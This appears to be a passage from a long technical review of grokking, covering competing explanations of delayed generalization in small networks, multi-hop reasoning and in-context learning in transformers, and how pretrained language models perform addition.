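Modular addition is particularly hard for a lazy network. In a wide perceptron with random weights, the similarity between two pairs of numbers depends on how many numbers they share in the same position. The training pairs most similar to (3, 5) are therefore those that start with 3 or end with 5. None of them has the answer 8, because changing only one of the two numbers always changes the sum. The initial features therefore favor wrong answers, and the network must learn new ones, such as waves, before it can use the training examples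 to answer unseen sums.

Prieto and colleagues confirmed that the way the numbers are represented affects when a network generalizes. They gave each number a random vector of 14 binary digits instead of a one-hot vector with 113 entries. Training and test accuracy then rose together without regularization. They attribute this to the shorter vectors being harder to memorize.

Kumar and colleagues studied the change from lazy to rich training mathematically on a simpler task, in which the right answer is the square of one particular combination of the inputs. With d inputs, a lazy network needs on the order of d² examples to learn this, while a network that learns features needs on the order of d. Between these amounts, a network can generalize only if its features change, so if they change late, it generalizes late. Test loss rose at first, while the network was approximating the square with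 a linear function, and fell later as the weights lined up with the right combination.

Their main control was a scale factor α that multiplies the network's output. With a large α, small changes in the weights produce large changes in the output, which makes training lazier. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and decreasing it removed the delay. They adjusted the learning rate to keep the initial speed of learning the same, so that speed doesn't explain the effect. α also controlled the delay in the one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 with cross-entropy. With α = 0.15, its training and test curves almost coincided.

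These experiments also suggest that large initial weights are linked to grokking because they make training lazier. A large output scale α does the same without changing the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues found that the two were interchangeable, since the effect depended on α multiplied by the square of the initial weight scale. *Position* (2025) accordingly describes grokking as the result of poorly scaled initialization and lists other ways to avoid it, including larger target outputs and smaller inputs.

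This account explains much of what the efficiency theory doesn't. A lazy network can store answers almost immediately using its random features, but the trigonometric algorithm requires features that don't exist yet. Kumar and colleagues present their results as counterexamples to theories based on weight norm, and the results do contradict the claim that the norm must fall. But α controls when the features change, and the experiments don't test whether it also affects which circuit a network ends up using after very long training. Measuring the dataset size at which networks ungrok for several values of α would test this. If α affects only the speed of learning, that size should stay the same.

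### An early preference and a late one

Lyu and colleagues connect lazy training to weight decay with a proof. They study networks without biases that start with large weights and have small but nonzero weight decay. Let s be the scale of the initial weights. At first the network fits the data lazily, with hardly any change in the direction of its weights, while weight decay shrinks their scale to about

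$$s\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

While this scale is large, tiny changes in direction are enough to fit the data. At t = (ln s)/λ the scale has fallen to about 1, and small changes are no longer enough. The weights then move toward a solution with a large margin for their norm. In the limit of large s, the network is still lazy slightly before this time and has left the lazy regime slightly after it, so the theory predicts that the transition is sudden as well as late. Raising s from 10 to 100 doubles this time, as does halving λ.

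In experiments on modular addition, larger initial weights and weaker weight decay both delayed generalization, which matches the direction of these predictions. The proof doesn't refer to circuits, but the bias it finds late in training, toward a large margin at a small norm, is similar to the one in the efficiency theory. The proof adds an early bias toward lazy solutions, which explains why the network memorizes first.

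The solution preferred late in training isn't always the one that generalizes better. Lyu and colleagues showed this with a very simple classifier, in which each input passes through its own two weights before the results are added. When only three inputs determined the answer, the early solution generalized poorly and the late one well, so the classifier grokked. On another dataset, where the early preference suited the task better, the classifier reached 100% on both the training and test sets and then suddenly got much worse on the test set, which they call "misgrokking". This resembles ungrokking without a change in the training data, as one would expect if the rule that generalizes is quick to learn but inefficient.

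The move from fixed to learned features doesn't require a neural network. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses a kernel machine, which makes predictions for new examples by comparing them with the training examples. After each fit, the method uses a quantity called the average gradient outer product to find which combinations of inputs most affect the predictions, then gives those combinations more influence in the next round of comparisons. According to Prieto and colleagues' summary, this method also groks modular arithmetic, and neither its training loss nor its test loss predicts when this happens.

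The kernel machine has no layers of weights for weight decay to shrink, so its results are good evidence that slow feature learning can produce the delay by itself. They are weaker evidence about why a neural network with both circuits would keep one and lose the other.

Delayed generalization can also occur without a memorizing circuit. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained a linear network, too simple to memorize the examples, on noisy data containing two patterns. The network learned one pattern, and its test error stayed much higher than its training error until it abruptly learned the other, which lowered both errors. The paper suggests that the word "grokking" may cover several different mechanisms. The two-circuit account is best supported in modular addition, where researchers have measured both circuits, and it may not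 apply to every late improvement.

### Is a good subnetwork enough?

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) argue that generalization depends on finding the right connections rather than on reducing the weight norm. They trained a perceptron on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, removed the smallest 60% of its weights, and reset the rest to their initial random values. When they retrained this smaller network, its test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy. "Lottery ticket" refers to the idea that a large random network contains a few small ones that happen to suit the task.

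The smaller network also had a smaller norm and fewer weights, so Minegishi and colleagues tested these explanations separately:

| Network | Speed of generalization |
|---|---|
| Subnetwork taken after generalization | Much faster than the original |
| Full network scaled to the same initial norm | Much slower than the subnetwork |
| Equally sparse network, pruned before training | No faster than the original |

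Subnetworks taken before the original network had generalized didn't fully generalize. The choice of connections therefore carries information about the rule the network learned during training.

A second experiment started with a network that had memorized its training data. The weights stayed fixed, and training could only choose which ones to remove. Average test accuracy was 92% after 2,000 epochs. Ordinary training with weight decay did better, reaching 100% by epoch 1,400, and combining the two methods was fastest at first.

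These results show that a small initial norm doesn't account for the subnetwork's speed. But the efficiency theory compares circuits at equal logits, whereas Minegishi and colleagues matched only the total norm at the start of training. The networks also had similar norms by the end. The pruning experiment doesn't separate structure from norm either, because removing a weight also reduces the norm.

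The subnetworks are more informative about speed. A network that already has suitable connections doesn't need to search for them, and Minegishi and colleagues found that such a network could generalize without weight decay. They conclude that weight decay helps the network explore structures, rather than helping by reducing weights. To test this against the efficiency theory, one could take subnetworks of equal size from several networks that had all generalized but needed different norms to produce the same logit. One could then train these subnetworks on less and less data. If only good connections matter, they should all stop generalizing at about the same dataset size. The efficiency theory predicts that the more efficient ones will still generalize on smaller datasets.

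### A preference for volume

The most direct alternative to the efficiency explanation is that generalizing solutions are more common. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) defines this as the claim that weight settings that generalize well occupy a large volume among all those that fit the training data perfectly. A training method that moved through these settings at random would then usually end up with a generalizing one, even without a preference for small weights.

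The norm depends on how large the weights are, while volume depends on how precisely they must be set. Suppose a lookup table needs 1,000 weights close to 0.1, a rule needs 500 weights close to 0.3, and each of these weights must stay within a tenth of its possible range. The other weights can take any value. If they are all zero, the squared norm is 10 for the table and 45 for the rule, so weight decay favors the table. But the table's settings fill a fraction 10<sup>−1000</sup> of the weight space and the rule's fill 10<sup>−500</sup>, so a random search would almost certainly find the rule first. In real networks, norm and volume may often favor the same circuit, because a circuit that uses few weights tends to have both a smaller norm and a larger volume.

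Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) estimated these volumes for a small transformer by counting weight settings at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They found that generalizing states occupy a much larger volume than memorizing ones. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on this estimate and compare the network's initial memorization to the formation of glass, which happens when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to settle into an ordered arrangement. In their account, training lowers the loss so quickly that the gradients almost vanish, and the network gets stuck before it can explore the larger region.

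The 2026 experiments tested the claim about getting stuck by training one-layer transformers on x² + y modulo 67. In the standard runs with weight decay, the distance the weights moved over 20 epochs fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 epochs and approached 0.0001 by the end of training. After the network memorized the data, the weights followed an almost straight path.

Chan and colleagues then disturbed this path by swapping random pairs of weights within a layer, and undid any swap that raised the training loss above its value at the start of training. Networks trained with these swaps and no weight decay generalized after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for networks with weight decay. Adding large random noise to the weights also sped up generalization.

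Swapping two weights doesn't change the layer's norm, so the swaps can't have worked by shrinking the weights directly. But the swaps also raise the loss, which creates a new gradient, and the updates that bring the loss back down could favor a more efficient circuit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that memorizing networks get stuck than that volume determines which solution they reach once they escape. Evidence that they get stuck adds to the efficiency theory's account of the delay.

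A related result counts against one simple version of the volume idea. In a flat region, small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, so a flat solution is surrounded by a large volume of weights with similar loss. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic with a method designed to find flat regions. Without weight decay, the method found by far the flattest solutions, but none of those networks generalized. With weight decay, 99% of runs generalized, although their solutions were considerably sharper.

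The paper concludes that weight norm can select between memorization and generalization but flatness alone can't. Training might still favor whichever kind of solution fills more total volume in weight space, since the space around one solution is weak evidence of how many others there are. Flatness can also be misleading with cross-entropy, because a very confident network's loss is near zero and barely changes when its weights move, whether it has learned the rule or a lookup table.

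A direct test would have to separate the effects of volume and norm. Researchers could take networks that have generalized and continue training them on smaller and smaller sets of sums. One group would train with weight decay and no added noise, and the other with random noise and no weight decay, its weights rescaled after each step to keep the norm constant. Both should eventually return to memorization, but perhaps at different dataset sizes. Researchers could predict those sizes from separate estimates of the volumes and of the circuits' efficiency. If the noisy networks returned to memorization at the size where the two volumes are equal, and this size differed clearly from D<sub>crit</sub>, volume would have an effect separate from that of norm.

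## Do transformers trained on reasoning and in-context learning tasks show the same competition?

Unlike modular addition, many rules operate on facts that a network has to store, such as who is married to whom. To study such rules, researchers have trained transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks that require either combining stored facts or learning from examples in the prompt.

### Combining two stored facts

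Suppose a network has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. It then has to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without first writing "Michelle" (called the bridge entity). It can either store the answer to the whole question or look up Michelle and then her year of birth.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built an artificial version of this task with 2,000 entities. Each had 20 relations to random other entities, which gave 40,000 single facts. The training set contained all 40,000 facts, along with a random portion of the two-step questions about 38,000 of them, the linked facts. The remaining 2,000, the isolated facts, appeared only on their own.

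In one run, an eight-layer transformer trained on about 274,000 two-step questions, or 7.2 per linked fact. It fitted the training data after about 14,000 training steps, and until then its accuracy on unseen questions about linked facts never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps. On questions that joined two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

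Wang and colleagues used two methods to track the change inside the network. With the logit lens, they multiplied an intermediate vector by the output matrix to see which entity scored highest. With causal tracing, they replaced an intermediate vector with one from an altered question and checked whether the answer changed.

In the finished circuit, the lower layers look up the bridge entity and place it at the position of the first relation ("wife") by layer 5. They carry the other relation ("born in") forward unchanged, and the layers above combine the two to look up the answer. When the network had just fitted its training data, the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5, but replacing it hardly affected the answer. Its influence grew greatly as the network generalized. The network therefore seems to have first mapped the question directly to a stored answer, and to have formed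 the lookup in the upper layers gradually.

Wang and colleagues explain the switch by circuit efficiency, using the number of stored items as a rough proxy for the parameter norm. The memorizing circuit has to store all the individual facts and all the two-step answers, about 314,000 items in this run. The generalizing circuit has to store at most 80,000 items, which are the individual facts and a second copy, in the upper layers, of those used in the second step. This advantage grows with the number of two-step questions per fact. With 18 questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Stronger weight decay also sped up generalization.

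They then varied the number of entities while keeping nine questions per fact, and the gap between fitting and generalizing hardly changed. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, and present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. But the same efficiency argument predicts this result, because each new entity adds 20 facts that the generalizing circuit must also store.

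The number of questions per fact also measures how much of the full table the network has seen. About 19 linked facts can follow each linked fact, so 7.2 questions per fact cover about 38% of the possible questions and 18 cover about 95%. For a fixed set of facts, there could still be a critical dataset size.

### Why isolated facts fail

Training does not push the upper layers to store a fact that never appears in the second step of a training question. Wang and colleagues supported this explanation with another task, comparing two entities' ages or other attributes. For these comparisons, the network could look up both facts at once in its lower layers, and it also generalized to isolated facts.

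Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the two-step experiment and tested all four combinations:

| Fact used first | Fact used second | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | Linked | Rises late to near 100% |
| Isolated | Linked | Rises later still |
| Linked | Isolated | Stays near chance |
| Isolated | Isolated | Stays near chance |

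*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) had reported the same order. To explain it, Zhang and colleagues took the layer-5 vector for a bridge entity from one fact and inserted it into a question that reached the same entity through another fact. In the example, they would take the vector for "Michelle" from a fact about someone's sister and insert it into the question about Barack's wife. Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. Vectors from linked facts began to work as the network generalized to new questions about those facts. Vectors from isolated facts began to work later, when the network began to use those facts successfully in the first step. Generalization thus depended on the lower layers representing Michelle the same way whichever fact led to her.

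The upper layers have a different problem. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the answer is already present at layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. These questions therefore don't train them to look up an isolated fact from the bridge entity's vector. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on isolated facts in the form of internal vectors, accuracy on the two failing combinations improved substantially.

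Sharing weights between the upper and lower layers also helps, because a fact stored for one step is then available for the other. Wang and colleagues found that this let the network combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than linked ones. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) got a similar result by changing the training data to present single facts in the position where the network handles the second step.

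Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained similar models on chains of two to four facts. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the length of the chain, while the number of layers needed grew linearly.

### Late generalization without the circuit

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether a transformer gains anything from the long training that grokking requires. They used the same kind of data, with 18 two-step questions per linked fact, and a transformer whose layers share weights. They tested it on questions that joined two isolated facts. The network fitted its training data by about 100,000 steps. The bridge entity became readable in its middle layers over the next 200,000 steps, but the network's answers to the test questions became reliable only after about a million steps.

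They then added training questions that joined an isolated fact with a linked one. They kept the test questions, which joined two isolated facts, out of training.

| Added questions | Generalization | Bridge entity readable when the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | Late | Yes |
| Isolated facts in both steps | Within 300,000 steps | Yes |
| Isolated facts in the second step only | Late | No |

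The network reached the same kind of circuit without the long delay when there were isolated facts in both steps. He and colleagues conclude that grokked and non-grokked models follow the same reasoning path, and that grokking gradually connects more stored facts to a path that already exists. They use the term "fake" grokking for what happened with isolated facts in the second step only, where the accuracy curve looked like grokking but the expected circuit was missing.

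These results contradict the earlier account less than they may seem to. The "non-grokked" model also generalizes, and differs only in having had more informative training data. The experiment therefore shows that the circuit can form without the delay, but not that a network that has only memorized already contains the circuit. With 18 questions per fact, Wang and colleagues also saw almost no delay on linked facts. The delay that He and colleagues studied was in extending the circuit to isolated facts, not in replacing stored two-step answers.

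The evidence for fake grokking also depends on the logit lens, which could miss a bridge entity that the network represents in a form the output matrix doesn't reveal. But a further experiment suggests the missing circuit made a difference. He and colleagues continued training their models on 2,000 new facts, together with 8,000 old ones and the two-step questions about those old facts. Models with the circuit could often use a new fact in the first step as soon as they had learned it. The fake-grokked models learned the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

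Even models with the circuit failed when the new fact was needed in the second step, although they found the right bridge entity. To succeed, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts. Sharing weights across layers evidently allows a network to use a fact in both steps, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### In-context learning appears and then fades

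In-context learning means using examples in the prompt to answer a question, without changing the weights. Suppose a prompt shows a handwritten character labeled 7, then another, unlabeled drawing of the same character. A network can answer 7 by finding the match in the prompt. If the character had the same label throughout training, the network can also recall the label from its weights. Recall is the memorizing strategy, because it fails when a prompt assigns new labels.

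Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts it could solve either by in-context learning or by recalling memorized labels. Each prompt had eight labeled drawings followed by an unlabeled one, and three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabeled one. Each of the 1,600 characters had a fixed label during training. To test for in-context learning, they randomly relabeled the characters in each prompt with 0 or 1, which made recall useless. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept decreasing.

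Singh and colleagues describe this as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. The network was memorizing the characters' labels. It could not have been memorizing whole prompts, because it saw at most 640 million of more than 10<sup>27</sup> possible ones.

Weight decay again favored the more general strategy. With a moderate penalty on the squared weights, in-context learning lasted throughout training. With too strong a penalty, it faded again, and the network didn't learn to recall labels either. Singh and colleagues infer that in-context learning needs a smaller norm than recall, which agrees with the efficiency theory, but they did not compare the norms directly. Penalizing only the attention layers didn't stop the decline in in-context learning, but penalizing only the feed-forward layers or only the image-processing layers reduced it. Recall therefore probably depends more on those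 layers than on attention.

The efficiency theory doesn't explain why the network switched to recall even when there was no penalty. In modular addition, both circuits can fit the training answers equally well, but here recall may reach a lower loss. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because some attention always goes to examples other than the right one. A label stored in the network's weights avoids this problem. If they are right, in-context learning comes first because it is quicker to learn, and recall replaces it because it fits the training data slightly better.

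Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer. Width didn't consistently help networks trained only on prompts that required in-context learning, so Singh and colleagues argue that the extra width helped mainly by reducing competition between in-context learning and recall for space in the network.

### Two strategies that share a layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a transformer small enough to examine part by part, with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each prompt contained two labeled drawings and one unlabeled drawing of characters from a set of 12,800.

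The strategy that replaced in-context learning combined recall with information from the prompt. The network could identify the right label only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt, though it could be paired with the wrong drawing. When the label was present, the network chose correctly between the prompt's two labels 98.7% of the time. When it was absent, accuracy was still only 0.08% after much longer training. Singh and colleagues call this strategy "context-constrained in-weights learning."

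The two strategies use the layers as follows:

| Strategy | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Copies each drawing's information to the label after it | Finds the label whose drawing matches the last one, and copies it |
| Constrained recall | Each label attends mainly to itself | Finds the label that training paired with the last drawing, and copies it |

Layer 2 does almost the same job in both strategies. Singh and colleagues tested this by taking networks saved at different times in training and replacing their layer 2 with the one from the end of training. The swap hardly changed the behavior of networks saved after the earliest stage, even those saved when in-context learning was dominant. When they instead fixed layer 1 as it was at a particular time, behavior stayed as it was at that time. The switch between strategies therefore happened in layer 1.

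Sharing a layer also helped in-context learning form. A network trained only on prompts that required in-context learning got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when given layer 2 from a network that had ended up with constrained recall. In a stricter test, layer 2 came from a network whose training data had never allowed in-context learning. This also worked, but only with layers saved after roughly 10 to 32 million prompts. Layers saved earlier hadn't developed enough, and later ones were probably too specialized.

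The help seems to go mostly from constrained recall to in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues prevented layer 1 from attending to the preceding drawing, in-context learning never appeared, but constrained recall developed at nearly its usual pace. But once constrained recall was fully formed, in-context learning no longer emerged.

They summarize these interactions in a small mathematical model. It learns four vectors, a, b, c and d, whose target values have stars:

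$$L=\left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\right)\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so each strategy works only if all three of its vectors are right. In-context learning uses a, b and c, while constrained recall uses d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c stand for layer 2. The last term penalizes keeping both a and d, which represents the competition for layer 1. Because the model multiplies the two errors, reducing either one lowers the loss, but when μ is positive, only constrained recall can bring it to zero. Constrained recall is slower to learn because d has 160 entries and a has 20.

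In simulations, the model first acquired in-context learning and then lost it, but kept it when μ = 0. This result suggested changing the prompts given to real networks. In the original prompts, the matching example was a different drawing of the same character. Singh and colleagues replaced it with an identical drawing, which makes matching easier and should remove the advantage of recall. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. This also supports the earlier suggestion that imperfect matching causes the decline.

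### Predicting when a network switches

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences made from ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for which symbol follows each one. They used between 4 and 2,048 chains for training. A network can work out which training chain produced a sequence and use its stored probabilities, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains. Either way, it can count single symbols or pairs of neighboring symbols, giving four strategies.

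A weighted average of the four strategies' predictions matched the trained network's predictions almost perfectly. When trained on 64 chains, the network moved from counting single symbols to estimating probabilities from pairs of symbols, and after about 1,000 steps it slowly shifted to relying on stored chains. Park and colleagues fitted the average's weights using only training chains, but the same weights also predicted how performance on new chains rose and fell.

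A network with four times the embedding size needed 16 times as many chains before estimation from pairs became visible. In modular addition, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer examples to generalize. In the chain task, a larger network can use its extra capacity to store more chains, which lowers the training loss, whereas a network that already adds correctly gains little from storing sums.

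Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this tradeoff into a formula. They trained transformers on sequences from n different tasks in three settings: estimating frequencies, linear regression and classification. The memorizing strategy assumes that a sequence comes from one of the n training tasks, and the generalizing strategy assumes that it could come from any task of the same kind. After t training steps, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

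$$\eta = \gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(n)-\Delta C(n).$$

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's training loss is, and ΔC measures how much more complex that strategy is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy requires. The network's predictions should then be an average of the two strategies' predictions, weighted by these odds.

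Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. The advantage in loss counts for more as training continues, so the network eventually memorizes. The switch comes when η = 0, at

$$t^*=\left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would make the network generalize for four times as long. Adding tasks makes memorizing more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, so the time the network spends generalizing grows faster than the number of tasks.

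With only three fitted numbers (α, γ and an exponent β inside ΔC), the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, explaining an average of 97% of the variance in linear regression. Wider feed-forward layers lowered the fitted penalty on complexity, which is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that wider networks memorize more.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, returned to the Markov chains and found evidence of two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower one, the network memorizes so quickly that it never learns to estimate probabilities from pairs. Between the thresholds, it learns to do so first and memorizes later. The time before it memorizes grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold, so halving the distance makes that time about four times as long. They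 propose that above the upper threshold the network generalizes indefinitely because it can't reliably store and retrieve so many chains.

The lower threshold thus depends on speed and the upper one on capacity. But Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with very many tasks. The results may not conflict, because they measured this on the simpler frequency task, where the model has less to store per task.

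### Competition without separate circuits

A weighted average of strategies can fit well even if the network doesn't contain a separate circuit for each one, so Gibson and colleagues looked for the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average value and measuring the effect on the output. The circuits for both strategies that count pairs use layer 1 to attend to the previous symbol, but they differ in layer 2. The generalizing circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads which symbols followed them. The memorizing circuit combines information from the whole sequence into a summary of the chain. The feed-forward layers use this summary to retrieve stored probabilities.

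Here the strategies share much of layer 1 and compete in layer 2, the reverse of what Singh and colleagues found with handwritten characters. Which parts of a network the strategies share therefore depends on the task and the architecture.

Strategies that share layers can still use different directions in the weights. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to complete pairs of symbols, either from the prompt or from memory. Learning was concentrated in four directions, three for in-context learning and one for recall. Training only the strengths of these four directions produced similar competition. The strategies may be separable in a network this simple.

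The idea of competition describes these tasks well, but the idea of two separate circuits is often misleading. Removing layer 2 from the character network would damage both strategies, while changing layer 1 switches between them. In the two-step task, the generalizing circuit is itself built from stored facts, and its first lookup is already present while the network still memorizes two-step answers. The circuit competes only with those memorized answers, not with the facts it is built from.

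Varma and colleagues measured efficiency by training networks that contained only one circuit and comparing their norms. If two strategies share a layer, each of those norms includes the shared weights, which the network needs whichever strategy it uses. The balance between the strategies then depends on the weights they don't share, so comparing whole networks could make the difference in efficiency look smaller than it is.

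## Do pretrained language models keep memorization and general rules in separate mechanisms?

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a number) in a large body of text. Some tokens, such as the answer to a sum, follow from a rule. Others, such as the words in the next line of a poem, do not, so a model can predict them reliably only by memorizing them. Results from small networks suggest that a model might use one mechanism to apply rules and another to recall memorized text. Researchers have found some such mechanisms in pretrained models, including a way of adding that resembles the trigonometric algorithm. But the mechanisms overlap, and much of what the models do falls somewhere between recall and computation.

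### What modular arithmetic would predict

If the efficiency theory applied directly to a language model, the model should learn a rule when the training data contains many examples of it and store the answers when there are only a few. Text that follows no rule would resemble the random labels in the noise experiments. Weight decay could prevent the model from storing such text, but it could never replace the text with a rule. Stored text and rules should therefore coexist, and they should be easier to separate by directions in the weights than by whole neurons.

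A large model has enough parameters to memorize the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such pairs, and at the rate Song and Ye measured, storing their sums would take about 97,000 parameters, or roughly 0.001% of a model with 8 billion. If such a model uses a rule anyway, it must be for some reason other than a lack of storage.

Varma and colleagues expect the efficiency of circuits and the speed at which they are learned to matter in realistic settings too, but they point out that their explanation depends on conditions that language models don't meet. Modular addition has one known rule, while predicting text takes spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else. The circuits for these skills probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they develop.

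Another condition is perfect training accuracy. Varma and colleagues compare circuits that both answer every training example correctly, but no circuit can always predict the next word, since "The weather today is" has many reasonable continuations. They therefore consider efficiency less well defined for language models. Weight decay also largely determines what happens after a small network has fitted its addition table, whereas a language model's loss stays well above zero, and reducing it continues to shape the weights throughout training.

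Grokking also requires many passes over the same examples, whereas language models see most of their text only once or a few times. When most examples are new, memorized answers help little, and learning the rule lowers the training loss directly. Neel Nanda made this point in a later comment on Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), an early account of the trigonometric algorithm. Nanda called grokking "a fragile and transitionary state". A network generalizes right away if it has slightly more data and memorizes right away if it has slightly less.

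The last condition may be the least realistic. Varma and colleagues' explanation for why test accuracy rises suddenly rather than gradually assumes that there are no circuits intermediate between memorizing and generalizing ones. Language offers many intermediate cases. For example, a model that has stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France can use it in sentences that weren't in its training data. Even recitation can be partly general. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, a model can piece together a memorized passage from several similar texts that only partly overlap.

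### Addition with waves in base 10

Arithmetic allows the closest comparison, because researchers know the rule and can test every case. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three pretrained models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They found that a model's internal vector for a number a is approximately a weighted combination of

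$$a,\quad \cos(2\pi a/T),\quad \sin(2\pi a/T)\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

The waves place the number on four circles, and the first term places it on a line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so the whole structure is called a generalized helix. The key frequencies of the small networks trained on modular addition varied with the random seed, but the periods of these circles fit base 10. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 2 shows whether the number is even.

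To compute 36 + 59 on the circle of period 10, the angle of 36, which is 216°, is added to the angle of 59, which is 324°. The sum is a full turn plus 180°, the angle for a last digit of 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the angle of 95. Neighboring numbers on this circle are only 3.6° apart, so the smaller periods help pick out the exact answer.

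Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in a sum, then replacing the new number's internal vector with the helix fitted to the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the complete original vector. Inserting a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by 3.1.

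They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices together at the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. This is close to the clock method, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that combines the angles. They suspect that the feed-forward layers do this using trigonometric identities. They add that the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses, since the helix of the sum had less effect on the output in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

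The same mechanism seems to serve other tasks. *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February, using circular features for the numbers. A network trained only on a table of months would not need ordinary addition, but the language model apparently reuses a mechanism it already has.

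### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They examined individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

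Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, so it helped with 226 − 68 = 158. Others responded to a range of input values or to a number's remainder after division. An automatic test matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. When its pattern is present, each neuron slightly raises the logits of many answers, and the correct answer gets the largest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers.

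To check that the patterns matter, the researchers removed all the neurons of one type and tested the model on problems to which that pattern applied. Average accuracy fell by about 29 points from 95%. Several patterns contribute to each answer, so removing one type often left enough support for the correct answer. Wrong answers occurred because the matching neurons raised the correct answer's logit too little, not because those neurons were missing.

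The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. In the modular addition networks too, each neuron favors many answers, and only their combined output singles out the right one. A neuron for even numbers or for a particular last digit fits the helix description, and one for a broad range such as 150 to 180 could arise from the line and the circle of period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons were mostly waves with the four periods.

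How well the parts work together remains in dispute. A fully trained modular addition network gets essentially every sum right, but GPT-J gets nearly one in five two-digit sums wrong. Even if the parts are waves, "heuristics" is a fair description of them when they overlap imperfectly and sometimes add up to a wrong answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism by examining copies of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. The heuristics developed gradually, and at every stage, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The researchers found no sign that a rule had replaced a memorized table. However, the copy from step 23,000 was the first with good accuracy, so the experiment could have missed an earlier table, particularly one that covered only the most common sums.

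### A table inside the rule

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds with two sets of features working in parallel. Researchers traced them in 2025 by replacing parts of the model with a more interpretable network, then testing the resulting explanation on the model itself. For 36 + 59, one set estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

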